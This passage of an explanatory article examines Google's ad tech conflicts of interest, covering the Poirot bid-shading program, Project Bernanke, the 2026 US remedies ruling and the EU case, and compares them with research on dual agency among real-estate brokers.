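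Google also did not explain the arrangement to the people paying for it. The name "Project Bernanke" became public in April 2021 because Google filed a court document without redacting it properly. Outside advertisers had not known of the system, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report that PYMNTS summarized in *Google’s “Project Bernanke,” Which Used Outsider Data To Boots Own Ads*. The states say publishers did not know either.

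### Poirot and the rival exchanges

Poirot is a harder case because, by Google's figures, advertisers gained substantially from it. It ran in DV360 and changed bids only for clients that had set a fixed bid per thousand impressions. Rival exchanges were leaving second-price auctions, some openly and others in effect, by raising price floors close to the highest bid. Clients that kept bidding the most they were willing to pay therefore risked being charged that full amount.

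*Poirot v2.0* (2018), an internal Google analysis signed only with the username ajaybangla, describes the method. DV360 ran small experiments that cut bids by different amounts. For each exchange and range of bids, it estimated the advertisers' surplus, which is the value of the ad space they won minus the price they paid. It used the advertiser's bid as a stand-in for that value. DV360 then applied the cut that gave the largest surplus. If the full bid gave the largest surplus, as it should in a true second-price auction, DV360 left the bid unchanged.

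Poirot reached full strength on July 19, 2017. A month later, Nirmal Jayaram of Google emailed his colleagues the results (Jayaram, 2017). Advertisers' surplus had risen 12% on the affected exchanges. DV360's spending had risen about 9% on AdX and fallen about 10% elsewhere, so AdX's share rose from 43% to 48%. Brinkema likewise found that Poirot led DV360's advertisers to spend an average of 9% more on AdX. The 7% figure in the Justice Department's closing argument comes from a March 2018 email by Google manager Payam Shodjai.

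The first version could not cut a bid below 60% of its original value. The 2018 version lowered that limit to 10%, which is why rival exchanges speak of cuts of up to 90%. But on AppNexus, then the largest rival exchange, the new version reduced bids in first-price auctions to 38% of their value. In a trial on 1% of traffic in August 2018, DV360's win rate on rival exchanges fell by 10.0% overall and by 21.2% for the fixed bids that Poirot changed. These falls were in addition to any caused by the first version.

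For the advertisers with fixed bids, the value of the space they won on those exchanges fell 13.2%, the amount they spent fell 31.4%, and their surplus rose 13.6%. A client that had been paying $60 for space worth $100 would, on roughly those percentages, now pay $41 for space worth $87. It would have fewer ads but be about $6 better off. ajaybangla also broke the results down by exchange:

| Rival exchange | Spending | Advertisers' surplus | Advertisers better off |
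|---|---|---|---|
| AppNexus | −50.4% | +28.7% | 84.7% |
| Casale Media (now Index Exchange) | −46.2% | +22.5% | 91.9% |
| Rubicon | −37.3% | +11.2% | 86.8% |
| OpenX | −65.2% | +12.6% | 75.1% |
| PubMatic | −37.8% | −7.8% | 70.5% |

Google gained too. Budgets limited about three-quarters of DV360's spending on rival exchanges, so clients who saved money there had more to spend elsewhere. Without adjusting for this effect, the trial showed AdX's revenue up only 0.34%. With the adjustment, ajaybangla projected a 7.29% rise for AdX and AdSense, Google's network for smaller sites. Total spending through DV360 would fall slightly, but Google collects an exchange fee on AdX and none on AppNexus, so its net revenue would rise by about $41 million a year. The Justice Department's complaint alleged that Poirot had moved about $200 million of spending from rivals to Google.

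### Would an independent tool have done the same?

An agent can profit from an act and still be loyal to its client; otherwise, no one could faithfully represent a client for a commission. The client needs to know whether the agent would have acted the same way without the provider's extra profit. For Poirot, the best available comparison is a buying tool whose owner has no exchange.

Such a tool would have cut bids in first-price auctions. Other companies' tools did so, and PubMatic's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed with other exchanges suing Google in New York, accepts that advertisers wanted this and sometimes paid for it. The AppNexus results also count in Google's favor. Where AppNexus ran true second-price auctions, Poirot left bids alone and DV360's spending there rose by 32.7%, which would be an unlikely result from a program written only to deprive rivals of revenue. The deeper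 cuts of 2018 also benefited advertisers by Google's own measure. The new model raised their surplus by about 5.5% with the limit left at 60%, and by about 13.5% with the limit at 10%.

An independent tool might also have helped AdX in this way, because its clients could save money under Last Look, which let AdX see the best rival bid as a price to beat. Suppose a client will pay $5, DV360 bids for it on both AdX and a first-price rival exchange, and nobody else wants the space. If DV360 bids the full $5 on the rival, the rival passes that bid on and AdX has to beat it, so the client bids against itself and pays $5. If DV360 cuts its bid on the rival to $2, AdX has to beat only $2, and the client's full bid wins on AdX for $2.01. The client saves $2.99 at the publisher's expense. Anyone running a buying tool who understood the system would have had a reason to do this, but Google also owned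 the system that made it the best way to serve the client.

The trial's results for PubMatic look worse for Google. DV360's fixed-bid clients spent 37.8% less there and ended up with 7.8% less surplus. Most individual advertisers did better, so a minority must have lost heavily. This may have been a fault in the model, which nobody would expect to be right about every exchange. But a company with no stake in AdX would have had more reason than Google to fix it before launch, because bids that failed on PubMatic freed money for AdX.

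Google's treatment of its own exchange, AdX, raises more doubt. From 2015, Google ran a program on AdX called Reserve Price Optimization, which replaced publishers' floors with higher ones based on each advertiser's past bids. In the states' example, Ford bids $15 and Toyota bids $12, and Ford pays $14.90 because AdX has estimated Ford's bid from its earlier ones. Google employees recognized that this pushed AdX toward a first-price auction, according to documents that PubMatic quotes. Poirot was meant to protect advertisers from the same practice on other exchanges.

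Yet Poirot never cut bids on AdX. In the 2018 trial, the new version made no measurable difference to advertisers' surplus there, which seems to show that there was nothing to protect them from. PubMatic alleges instead that the two Google teams worked together to keep AdX just short of what would trigger Poirot. It says that staff preparing a new version of the floor program once noticed that the upcoming version of Poirot would react to it, and changed their plans. The trial result is consistent with either explanation.

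If the allegation is right, advertisers on AdX gained because the threat of lower bids led the exchange to set less aggressive price floors, as one would want from a buying tool. But DV360's clients would have gained from the same restraint on every exchange, and Google told only its own exchange about Poirot. The European Commission reached a similar conclusion when it fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025. In passages PubMatic quotes, it found that Poirot was not an "objective" methodology and that Google could have given rivals the same information and the same chance to test their auctions. Google has asked an EU court to annul the decision. There is a fair reason for secrecy, but it applies to AdX as much as to any other exchange. An exchange that knows what the software looks for can overcharge by just little enough to avoid detection, and ajaybangla noted that exchanges had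 already adapted to the first version.

Motive is a less useful test. AdExchanger's *DOJ vs. Google, Your Day Three Download* reports from the trial that, in the same March 2018 exchange, Shodjai wrote that "the problem is that HB exists", meaning header bidding, and called Poirot "quite effective". R. Ravi, an academic who testified for the government, said that Poirot and several other features seemed designed to favor Google's products. But when Jayaram sent his results, the executive who replied singled out the improvement for advertisers. Google probably had both motives. A client can't tell which one decided a particular bid, but it can, at least in principle, check whether its bids fell on every exchange where a lower bid would have helped.

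### What the advertisers knew

Google gave DV360's advertisers some notice of Poirot, which it launched under the name "Optimized fixed CPM Bidding" (CPM is the price per thousand showings), and they could opt out. PubMatic alleges that they never had that choice, but the internal emails contradict this, since Jayaram counted 15 partners, with about 1% of spending, that had opted out. Advertisers may not have understood from the name what Poirot did. In the same email chain, product manager Tobias Maurer planned a simple update to the help pages and "reactive" communication by the sales staff, meaning that they would explain the change to clients who asked. According to PubMatic, the setting was labeled "bid optimization", with nothing to indicate that it lowered bids on other companies' exchanges and left bids on AdX unchanged.

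An advertiser that already lowered its own bids could lose money if it wasn't told that Poirot lowered them too. Google calculated its figures as if each bid were the full value of the space. Suppose an advertiser that values a space at $7 has worked out that AppNexus runs first-price auctions and has already lowered its bid to $4.50. Poirot would still cut that bid to 38% of its amount, or $1.71. The advertiser would start losing auctions it had expected to win, without knowing why. Maurer planned to suggest that clients who had trouble spending their budgets start by raising their bids. An advertiser that used one bid everywhere and took this advice would also bid more on AdX, where Poirot didn't lower bids and the exchange set price floors based on past bids.

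Maurer's email raises another problem, which would exist even if Google had no exchange. Google dropped a plan to try Poirot on some advertisers first because those left out might outperform those included, probably by winning the ad spaces that the others gave up. So even if lowering every client's bids benefits them all, one client may do better still if its own bids are not lowered. DV360 was the biggest buyer on many exchanges, and prices there fell by almost 10% after Poirot launched. No single advertiser could have caused that drop by lowering its own bids. A tool with many clients owes loyalty to each of them, and the best policy for the group was not necessarily the best for any one client.

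Neither disclosure nor good results would settle the matter alone. If Google had explained Poirot fully, including its treatment of AdX, most advertisers might well have kept it on, and the bid cuts would then be easy to defend. Advertisers accounting for only 1% of spending turned it off, but that is weak evidence that the rest agreed, because few of them would have known what they were agreeing to.

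### The cases still open

The Texas-led case comes closest to testing what clients knew, because it includes deceptive trade practice claims as well as antitrust ones. In June 2025 Judge Sean Jordan ruled that a jury could hear antitrust claims from a dozen states and deception claims from 15, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Must Face Jury on State Ad-Tech Antitrust Claims* (2025). On July 17 he postponed the trial until final judgment in the Virginia case, to see whether that judgment would narrow the issues (Berg, *Google Gets AGs' Ad Tech Trial Delayed In Texas*, 2025). That is the latest reported step in the Texas case. In the Virginia case, Brinkema ruled on remedies in September 2026, and Google is appealing.

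Two of Google's competitors have also sued, and both cases are still pending after the remedies ruling, according to PPC Land (2026). Index Exchange sued in Virginia on November 10, 2025, on a single count of monopolization. It cites Poirot's cuts of up to 90% to bids on rival exchanges while DV360 bid in full on AdX. Teads, an advertising company, filed seven counts in New York on August 3, 2026. Its main complaint is that about 90% of Google Ads' demand goes only to AdX, and it uses the comparison with an independent tool to measure the harm. Teads calculates that if Google Ads had bid through other exchanges as its competitors do, those exchanges would have won 6.88 trillion more ad showings between 2017 and 2023, over a quarter of the volume they would then have had. Google has yet to contest this estimate at trial.

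Publishers are further along. Claims Journal's *Google Faces $3.2 Billion Damage Claims on Ad-Tech Monopoly* (2026) reports that on September 30, 2026, Judge Kevin Castel in New York allowed jury trials on claims of more than $3.2 billion over AdX, including about $1.7 billion for a class of some 5,000 publishers. Google said it would defend the remaining claims in court. By late October it was asking Castel to pause a scheduled trial during its appeal in the Virginia case, which the publishers opposed, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. Advertisers, whose bids the two programs changed, have mostly pursued their claims outside court. In April 2026 Claims Journal reported that Google faced mass arbitration by advertisers seeking billions of dollars, and arbitration is usually private.

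## The remedy: conduct rules instead of a break-up

In her 2025 opinion, Judge Brinkema found that Google had broken the law but did not decide on a remedy. The plaintiffs wanted Google to give up the exchange that sat between its buying tools and its ad server. Google offered to follow new rules if it could keep all three. After a second trial in September and October 2025, Brinkema ruled on September 2, 2026, that Google could keep them, and she adopted most of the rules the two sides had proposed.

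### What a break-up would have separated

The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) would have required Google to sell AdX to a buyer the plaintiffs approved. Google would have had about a year to sign a contract and another 18 months to move the exchange onto the buyer's systems. The proposal would also have barred Google from running another exchange for open-web display ads during ten years of supervision.

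Google would also have published DFP's "final auction logic", the code that picks the winning ad and sets its price. A neutral organization would have maintained the published version, and Google would have switched off its own copy. Each publisher could have chosen which version ran its auctions. A publisher that suspected DFP of favoring AdX could have hired a programmer to read the code. Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP only if a court-appointed monitor decided, two to four years after the other changes, that competition still required it.

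Even this plan would not have given advertisers and publishers fully separate representatives. Google would have lost the marketplace but kept its buying tools and, for some years at least, most of the publishers' ad server. The plaintiffs therefore also asked for rules on bidding, so the choice was between rules alone and rules combined with a partial separation.

| | Plaintiffs, November 2025 | Google, September 2025 | Court, September 2026 |
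|---|---|---|---|
| AdX | sell | keep, but send live bids to rival ad servers | keep, but send live bids to rival ad servers |
| DFP's auction code | publish as open source | keep closed | keep closed, but explain how auctions work |
| Rest of DFP | sell if still necessary | keep | keep |
| Google Ads | must not favor Google's products | not covered | must not favor Google's products |
| DV360 | must not favor Google's products | not covered | not covered |
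| Monitoring | ten years | three years | six years |

Google made substantial concessions between its first proposal and the ruling. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google's executives made new offers while testifying, and after the trial the company submitted a revised proposal with further concessions, including the one on Google Ads. Digiday reported that by closing arguments, Google's lawyer described the two sides as "largely aligned" in principle on the conduct rules.

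### Why the judge refused

Brinkema called a forced sale "neither realistic nor needed", as quoted in TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. PPC Land reports that she saw no obvious buyer, since a purchase by Microsoft would raise its own antitrust questions. She also thought a sale would take three to five years, with appeals delaying it further, in a market that changes faster than that. The disruption might hurt small publishers that use DFP for free. She expected conduct rules to start working much sooner.

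She also accepted the argument in Google's post-trial brief (Google, 2025) that courts had not ordered a sale in tying cases. International Salt, for example, had required customers who leased its machines to buy its salt too. In that 1947 case, the company had to offer the machines on equal terms but kept them. The plaintiffs replied that Google had illegally acquired two monopolies, and that the Supreme Court had routinely approved break-ups in such cases.

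The salt precedent fits the tie between AdX and DFP fairly well. It is less helpful on divided loyalty, because International Salt did not act as its customers' agent. Ending the tie lets a publisher use a different ad server, but a publisher that stays with DFP still has an agent owned by the company bidding against it.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), a critical reading of the unsealed opinion, adds that Brinkema thought AI might "threaten the stability and growth" of open-web display advertising. The plaintiffs had argued that AI would strengthen Google's position, partly because its AI products were drawing readers away from publishers' sites.

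### The rule for Google Ads

Google's ownership of AdX and DFP may no longer be a reason for Google Ads to steer bids toward them. This rule addresses Google Ads' practice of bidding for most display space only through AdX, the clearest example of a buying tool held back for its provider's benefit. Google Ads also may not bid directly into DFP. Without that ban, Google could obey every rule about AdX and still rebuild the old connection between Google Ads and DFP by bypassing the exchange.

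A publisher could test for favoritism by randomly offering similar ad spaces through either AdX or a rival exchange. Suppose Google Ads' bids average $5.00 on AdX and 3% less on the rival, and typically vary by about $2 either way. The publisher would need roughly 2,800 bids through each exchange for a four-in-five chance of detecting that 15-cent gap. A large newspaper site could collect those quickly, but it would have more trouble showing why the gap exists. The rival exchange might pass on less information about the reader, which would be a good reason to bid less.

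Montoya also describes an exception that lets Google Ads favor AdX if an advertiser's instructions about return on investment call for it. A tool that serves the advertiser needs this exception, because AdX will sometimes be the best place to buy. But an advertiser who gives the tool a target and a budget has not really chosen an exchange, and Google's software would still decide which exchange met the target.

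The rule requires Google to treat exchanges and publishers equally, which is a narrower duty than loyalty to advertisers. A tool that overcharged advertisers by 50 cents on every exchange would still treat the exchanges equally. The rule would probably stop Google from using a pool like Project Bernanke's to reward publishers that stayed with its products. It would not obviously require Google to return the pooled money to the advertisers who had paid it.

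The order does not cover DV360, which is a large gap because DV360 ran Poirot. The plaintiffs' proposal would have covered both DV360 and Google Ads. According to Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, the draft judgment also excludes several kinds of advertising, including mobile apps, social media, connected television and most online video. An advertiser that uses Google Ads for both websites and apps would have this protection for only part of its budget.

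### Rules for the exchange and the ad server

AdX must send live bids to rival ad servers. This gives publishers less reason to stay on DFP, since a publisher such as Gannett could change ad servers without losing the half of its automated ad revenue that came through AdX. In its proposed order, Google (2025) had offered to charge publishers that switched no more than it would have charged them through DFP, and to let them share their AdX bid data, including losing bids, with the new ad server.

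That data would help a publisher notice if AdX treated a rival ad server worse than DFP. The publisher could divide its traffic between the two, then compare how often AdX bids, how much, and how quickly. Equal treatment would not lower AdX's 20% fee, however, because a publisher could pay the same high fee through either ad server.

Google must also connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the open-source software that many publishers use for header bidding. In the version the plaintiffs proposed, DFP would send Prebid the floor price and information about the reader. Prebid would then collect bids from the buyers the publisher had chosen and return them to DFP. With AdX connected, a publisher could have AdX bid in Prebid alongside OpenX and the other bidders, without giving it a special place inside DFP.

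Prebid's code is public, so publishers can check how it ranks bids and keep their own records. If OpenX bid $5.00 through Prebid and DFP gave the space to AdX for $4.80, the publisher could question that specific decision. DFP's code would still be closed, though, and there might be a legitimate reason for the decision, such as an allowance for ads that fail to load. The draft judgment also requires Google to connect only to versions of Prebid that meet certain conditions. One is that nobody has modified them in ways that degrade the information passing between the systems. Google and a publisher could easily disagree about whether a modification does that.

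The order also bans First Look and Last Look, which let AdX buy before its rivals or after seeing their best price. Google says it stopped using both years ago, and Rijo (2026) notes in *Digital Content Next says Google must now deliver ad tech fixes* that Google removed the unified pricing rules in December 2025. These bans therefore mainly prevent Google from bringing the practices back.

Unified pricing would be the easiest to spot, because a publisher could no longer set a floor of $1.20 for AdX and $1.00 for OpenX. First Look would show up as sales to AdX at prices below live offers from other exchanges. Last Look would leave a pattern in the winning prices. AdX could win at $5.01 every time if it could see a rival's $5.00 bid, whereas without seeing the bid it might win at $5.60 one time and $7.20 another.

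But Google may not need to see today's bid to benefit from running the ad server. DFP's records could show what a rival exchange usually pays for a particular kind of reader, and a buying tool with access to them could closely estimate the $5.00. In his public statement on the ruling, Jason Kint, who heads the publishers' association Digital Content Next, called more generally for real limits on Google's use of data across its businesses. The parties were still disputing data rights in October.

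### Disclosure and the monitor

Google agreed to disclose how its auctions work and to give customers and competitors more data. This should help publishers that currently see only the result of an auction. Disclosure is a weaker safeguard than the open-source plan, because a written explanation can be incomplete or out of date, while a publisher running the published code would know which rules decided the sale. Advertisers using DV360 also gain no right to learn when the tool changes their bids.

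A monitor with a technical committee will have to fill much of this gap. Both sides' 2025 proposals gave the monitor access that no publisher has, to source code and employees. The monitor could find out why Google Ads bid 15 cents less on a rival exchange, and could catch a biased program before its effects appeared in anyone's sales.

The proposals differed more on what would happen after the monitor found something. The plaintiffs wanted Google to provide access within 72 hours and to have almost no right to object to the monitor's completed work. Under Google's first proposal, the monitor would have told the plaintiffs promptly about a suspected breach, but Google would ordinarily have had at least 30 days to respond before anyone went to court. If an outsider complained, Google would have had the same time to respond before the monitor told the plaintiffs. The proposal would also have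 barred the monitor from making public statements. Google later offered a longer monitoring period and more access, but in October the two sides still disagreed about the monitor's powers.

The monitor will also depend on complaints, and Montoya reports that Brinkema rejected almost all the proposed protections against retaliation. A publisher that gets half its automated revenue through AdX might reasonably hesitate to accuse Google of breaking the rules.

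### Can conduct rules work?

Even the plaintiffs' lead economist agreed, when Brinkema questioned him, that a sale would be unnecessary if the court had well-designed rules and enforced them. According to Google's brief, all the plaintiffs' fact witnesses also said that the company's proposed remedies would restore competition if Google followed them.

In the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025), the plaintiffs argued that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways too subtle to detect, and that it had often replaced one unfair practice with another. They also warned that conduct rules would leave the court managing the industry's technical details for years.

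Some of their argument holds even if Google obeys every rule. Companies will spend money building a new ad server, and publishers will pay to switch to it, only if they expect fair access to AdX to last. If they expect Google to find a way around the rules or wait for them to expire, they may do neither, and DFP will keep its customers. A sale would have changed the incentives too, because an independent owner of AdX would gain nothing from pushing publishers toward DFP.

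All but one of the outside industry witnesses told the court that conduct rules would not be enough, but several of them worked for competitors that would have gained from a sale. The exception was Elizabeth Douglas, the chief executive of wikiHow, which received 10–15% of its yearly revenue from Google under a licensing agreement.

Google argued that it would have strong reasons to comply, because a breach would expose it to the court's penalties and to private lawsuits seeking billions of dollars. It also stressed the risk of moving a system that handles 55 million bid requests a second. But penalties deter only the breaches that someone is likely to discover. A sale would also have required supervision, because AdX's new owner could have paid Google to send it more bids. The plaintiffs' own proposal would have banned such payments.

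France had already tried conduct rules. In June 2021 its competition authority fined Google €220 million for favoring its own ad server and exchange, and Google promised to make them work better with rivals' products. At the US remedies trial, the plaintiffs presented evidence that Google had violated remedies imposed by foreign authorities over the same practices. Brinkema gave this evidence little weight, according to Montoya, and reasoned that courts do not break up companies to make certain they never break the law again. Arnaud Créput, who runs the French advertising company Equativ, was among the witnesses who said conduct rules would not be enough.

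A proven breach in France would count heavily against relying on Google's promises, though it would also show that a regulator could detect a breach. The European Commission later found that Google's abuse had lasted from 2014 to 2025, which includes the years after the French settlement. This does not show that Google broke its promises in France, because the Commission considered a wider range of conduct, including Poirot. But it suggests that those promises left much of the conflict of interest in place.

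### The European case

In September 2025, the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion and told it to propose a way to end its conflicts of interest across the advertising supply chain. That goal is closer to the problem of divided loyalty than the US court's task of restoring competition. In November, Google offered conduct rules much like those Brinkema later adopted.

PPC Land reports that Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, has indicated that a structural remedy appears necessary. The competition lawyer Damien Geradin called Google's offer "entirely useless". As of early September 2026, the Commission had not chosen a remedy, and Google's court challenge to the Commission's decision, filed in January, was pending. The Commission could therefore still order Google to sell AdX, which the US court refused to do.

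### The unsigned judgment and the appeals

Brinkema gave the US parties 30 days to turn her ruling into a single proposed judgment. They filed one on October 2, 2026, with both sides' versions of the disputed passages. The plaintiffs wanted Google to open AdX to rivals within six months, while Google wanted 12, and up to 24 for publishers outside the United States. Google also wanted the judgment to state that the rules for Google Ads did not rest on any finding that the tool had market power. Brinkema had not signed the draft when Rijo described it on October 6.

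Her opinion called for the judgment to take effect 60 days after she entered it and for Google to implement the rules within 15 months. Montoya estimates that this will leave about five of the six years for competition to recover.

Appeals could reduce that time or change the outcome. Google is appealing, and the Justice Department praised the ruling in September but kept its right to challenge the refusal of a break-up, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Before the ruling, Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) estimated that a full round of appeals could take 18 to 30 months. Google's 2025 proposal would have paused its deadlines while a court suspended the rules, so publishers could wait until 2028 or later for live AdX bids in another ad server.

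## Human brokers who act for both sides

Clients of human agents normally have a legal right to loyalty, a right that Judge Brinkema's ruling did not give Google's customers. Real-estate agents and stockbrokers have long worked for firms that serve both sides of a sale, and researchers have measured how their clients fared.

### What consent allows

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) states the duty of loyalty in section 8.01. The duty covers everything connected with the agent's work for the principal. Section 8.03 bars an agent from dealing with its principal as the other party to a transaction, or on the other party's behalf. A man who secretly bargained for both the buyer and the seller of the bicycle would therefore breach his duty to each of them, whatever the price. Neither would have to prove what an independent agent could have got, and a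 court could make him give up his fee.

Section 8.06 lifts the ban if the principal consents. In obtaining that consent, the agent must act in good faith, deal fairly, and disclose every fact that the agent knows, or should know, would reasonably affect the principal's judgment, unless the principal already knows the fact or doesn't want to know it. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a specified type of transaction that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the agent's work. For example, a homeowner can agree to let her agent show the house to buyers the agent also represents. A clause letting the agent act against her at any time would be too broad to meet this condition.

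An agent who then acts for both clients must still treat each fairly and in good faith. The agent must tell each client about the other, along with anything else that would reasonably affect their judgment. Taken literally, this includes the other client's price limit, since few facts would affect the bicycle buyer's judgment more than knowing the seller will take $80. But under section 8.05 the agent must also keep each client's secrets. In practice, the clients can avoid this conflict by agreeing beforehand on what the agent will keep from them.

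Illinois has written such an agreement into its licensing law. The consent form in the Illinois General Assembly's *Dual agency* lets an agent with two clients explain terms and closing costs, help arrange inspections, disclose hidden defects and show both clients what comparable homes sold for. The agent may not reveal what price a client would accept unless that client gives permission. The agent also may not suggest a price for the buyer to offer or the seller to accept. In the bicycle sale, such an agent could show both people the prices of similar bicycles but could not advise the buyer to start at $85.

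These clients give up much of what people hire a bargaining agent for. The form describes the price as the result of the clients negotiating "on their own behalf". A dual agent who follows it keeps secrets and stays honest, but does not make a full effort to get either client a better price. The secrecy is also incomplete, because the agent may tell the seller about the buyer's financial qualifications. If a buyer offers $450,000 and the seller learns that a bank has approved the buyer for a $500,000 purchase, the seller knows the buyer could probably pay more.

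A firm can keep giving price advice by assigning a different agent to each client, which the industry calls designated agency. The Illinois General Assembly's *Relationships between licensees and consumers* makes this the default in the state. Each agent can then bargain for one client, though both work for a firm that collects commission from both sides of the sale.

California's Supreme Court gave less weight to the separation between two agents of the same firm. In *Horiike v. Coldwell Banker Residential Brokerage Co* (2016), as summarized by Justia, one firm represented the buyer and the seller of a house through different agents. The advertised floor area did not match the public records. The court held that the seller's agent owed the buyer the same duty as the firm did to find and disclose the discrepancy. California still bars a dual agent from revealing either side's price limit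 without permission.

Other states go further. In 2021, eight of them effectively prohibited dual agency, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2021).

### Why an agent wants both commissions

Suppose a house would sell for $400,000 with a 5% commission, which the seller's agent and the buyer's agent normally split equally. An agent who represents both sides earns $20,000 instead of $10,000. If another buyer with their own agent would pay $410,000, selling to them would leave the seller with $9,500 more after commission, but the seller's agent would earn only $10,250, which is $9,750 less than they would earn by representing both sides.

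Deng, Seiler and Sun (2019), in *Brokerage Choice, Dual Agency and Housing Market Strength*, model this choice. The agent compares *b*<sub>in</sub>*P*<sub>in</sub> with *b*<sub>ex</sub>*P*<sub>ex</sub>, where *P* is the best offer from inside or outside the firm and *b* is the agent's share of the price in each case. If the share doubles on an inside sale, the outside buyer has to offer more than twice as much to win. The model assumes that the agent alone decides whether to sell, but a real homeowner who sees a higher offer can, and would, insist on taking it.

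However, the agent can keep the higher offer from arriving. The Consumer Federation describes agents who delay putting a home on the multiple listing service (MLS), the database where agents advertise homes to one another, and then make it hard for other buyers' agents to show the property.

The timing of sales fits this account. Brastow and Waller (2013), in *Dual Agency Representation*, found that dual-agency sales are more likely near the beginning or end of the seller's contract with the agent. At the beginning, few outsiders know about the house, and near the end, the agent may be about to lose the client. The timing could also be innocent, since an agent might have a suitable buyer waiting on the first day or work harder as the deadline approaches. These homes also sold faster, which many sellers want.

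### What happened to prices

The largest overall price reduction comes from some of the oldest data. Gardiner, Heisler and colleagues (2007), in *The Impact of Dual Agency*, studied about 2,000 Hawaii home sales from before and about 2,000 from after a 1984 law that required agents to disclose in writing when one firm represented both sides. They estimated how price depended on a home's characteristics, then measured how far dual-agency sales departed from that pattern. Before the law, dual agency lowered the price by 8.0%, or $24,000 on a $300,000 home.

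Deng and colleagues found much smaller losses in Hampton Roads, Virginia, between 1993 and 2013. Prices were 1.31% lower when both sides used the same firm and 1.89% lower when they used the same person. They started with about 300,000 sales and based their main analysis on homes that had sold more than once, because the earlier sale helped them account for qualities missing from the records. They also adjusted for the fact that firms handle both sides of more sales when the market is weak.

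The figure for firms includes sales handled by only one agent, which made up about two-thirds of same-firm sales in the full data. A rough calculation from these averages puts the loss at only about 0.2% when a firm assigned two different agents. That estimate is shaky because the comparison groups differ, but it suggests that giving each client a separate person may remove much of the harm.

The most recent estimate is in Zillow's *Selling with one agent on both sides cost home sellers $1.49 billion* (2026), which compares sale prices from 2023 to 2025 with Zillow's own estimates of each home's value three months earlier, adjusted for local price changes. One agent represented both sides in 4.7% of the roughly 6.8 million sales that met its criteria, and the estimated loss was about $2,165 per seller. Zillow benefits when sellers advertise homes publicly, and it released this figure alongside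 an attack on private listings. Paul Carrillo, an economist at George Washington University, told RISMedia (2026) that theory would predict the direction of Zillow's results, but that the totals in billions of dollars rested on very strong assumptions. One difficulty is that a seller who badly wants a quick sale may both accept the agent's own buyer and settle for less.

In *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate a Cause for Concern?*, Kadiyali, Prince and Simon (2014) found that dual agency had no overall effect on the price in 10,888 sales on Long Island, New York, from 2004 to 2007. They also found little evidence that banning dual agency would leave people better off.

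But the study's average combined two effects that pulled in opposite directions. An earlier version, *Is Dual Agency in Real Estate Transactions a Cause for Concern?*, describes agents who persuade a seller to set a high asking price because a buyer the firm represents is likely to accept it. Other agents press the seller to take less. If one buyer overpays by $10,000 and a seller in another sale loses $10,000, the average is zero, although each had a disloyal agent. A test that measures only a consistent tilt toward buyers or sellers would miss both cases.

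The price difference under dual agency also depends on who owns the house. Johnson, Lin and Xie (2015), in *Dual Agent Distortions in Real Estate Transactions*, likewise found no effect on average. But dual agency came with a price 6.35% higher when agents were selling their own homes, 5.14% lower when banks owned the homes, and 25.10% lower when the government did. The last figure seems too large for weak bargaining alone, and some of those homes may have been in worse condition than the records showed. Still, the price difference was most favorable to the seller when the agent was the seller. Illinois forbids dual agency when agents are selling their own homes.

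The evidence on separate agents is mixed, too. In an earlier version of their paper, Kadiyali and colleagues reported little difference between sales with one agent and sales with two agents from the same firm. They explain in a footnote, based on conversations with people in the trade, that firms often hold regular meetings where agents describe their listings and what their buyers are looking for, and that agents also share information about clients informally. This may explain the result, since two agents who discuss their clients with each other protect them less than two who don't.

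### Steering, and what disclosure changed

An agent can steer a buyer to the wrong house even if the price is fair. The agent might show the firm's own listings first, or show the buyer some unattractive homes listed by other firms before the one the firm wants to sell. Han and Hong (2015), in *Understanding In-House Transactions in the Real Estate Brokerage Industry*, looked for such steering in more than 200,000 sales in a large North American city between 2001 and 2009. The same firm represented both sides in about a fifth of the sales, far more than would be expected if buyers and sellers had picked their firms independently.

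Han and Hong could not see the bonuses that firms paid for in-house sales, so they compared two ways of paying agents. At traditional firms, agents hand over part of every commission, so the firm gains when its agents represent both the buyer and the seller. At other firms, agents pay a fixed fee and keep the whole commission. Buyers whose agents worked at traditional firms were 1.1 percentage points more likely to buy in-house. The difference grew to 4.2 points when the seller's side offered the buyer's agent less than the usual 2.5%.

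Traditional firms might be better at matching their own clients. To test this, Han and Hong used a March 2006 law that required agents to tell clients in writing, before any offer, whom they represented. After the law took effect, the link between agents' pay and in-house sales weakened substantially. This points to steering, because telling buyers about a conflict would not make a good match any worse.

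They then estimated how many buyers got a poor match. They inferred each buyer's tastes from the house the buyer chose, and compared that house with similar ones listed by other firms. By this measure, 64.3% of in-house buyers did at least as well as they would have elsewhere, with a typical gain worth about $25,500. The other 35.7% would have preferred a house listed by another firm, and their typical loss was about $18,400.

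That 35.7% is an upper limit on harmful steering, because some buyers may have accepted a slightly worse house for an easier purchase. It leaves out, though, agents who steered buyers toward a house that happened to suit them. A steered buyer's purchase is also a poor guide to what that buyer wanted, a weakness in the method that more data can't fully fix. Han and Hong allow for mistakes in buyers' choices, but they have to assume that those mistakes aren't systematically related to the houses' features.

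Disclosure reduced the problem but did not end it. The share of in-house buyers with a good match rose from 62.0% before the law to 68.1% after it. In-house sales fell from 19.4% of all sales to 17.4%, and Han and Hong estimate that the share would have fallen only to 18.8% without the law. They estimate the benefit to buyers at $690 million, or about 2.2% of the value of the homes sold after the law took effect. Nearly a third of in-house buyers still seem to have bought a house that suited them less well than one listed elsewhere.

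After Hawaii's disclosure law took effect, the price loss from dual agency fell from 8.0% to 1.4%, according to Gardiner and colleagues. Dual-agency homes sold about 8.5% faster than other homes before the law and 8.1% faster afterward. The study had no comparison state, so a change in the housing market could explain part of the drop in the price loss. If disclosure was the cause, it could have made agents more careful or led the sellers most at risk to refuse dual agency.

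Under both laws, the client received a warning while they could still act on it. A home buyer makes one large decision over several weeks and can ask to see other houses. Google's advertisers had thousands of automated decisions made for them every hour, so a notice about each one would have been useless.

### Stockbrokers and the best price

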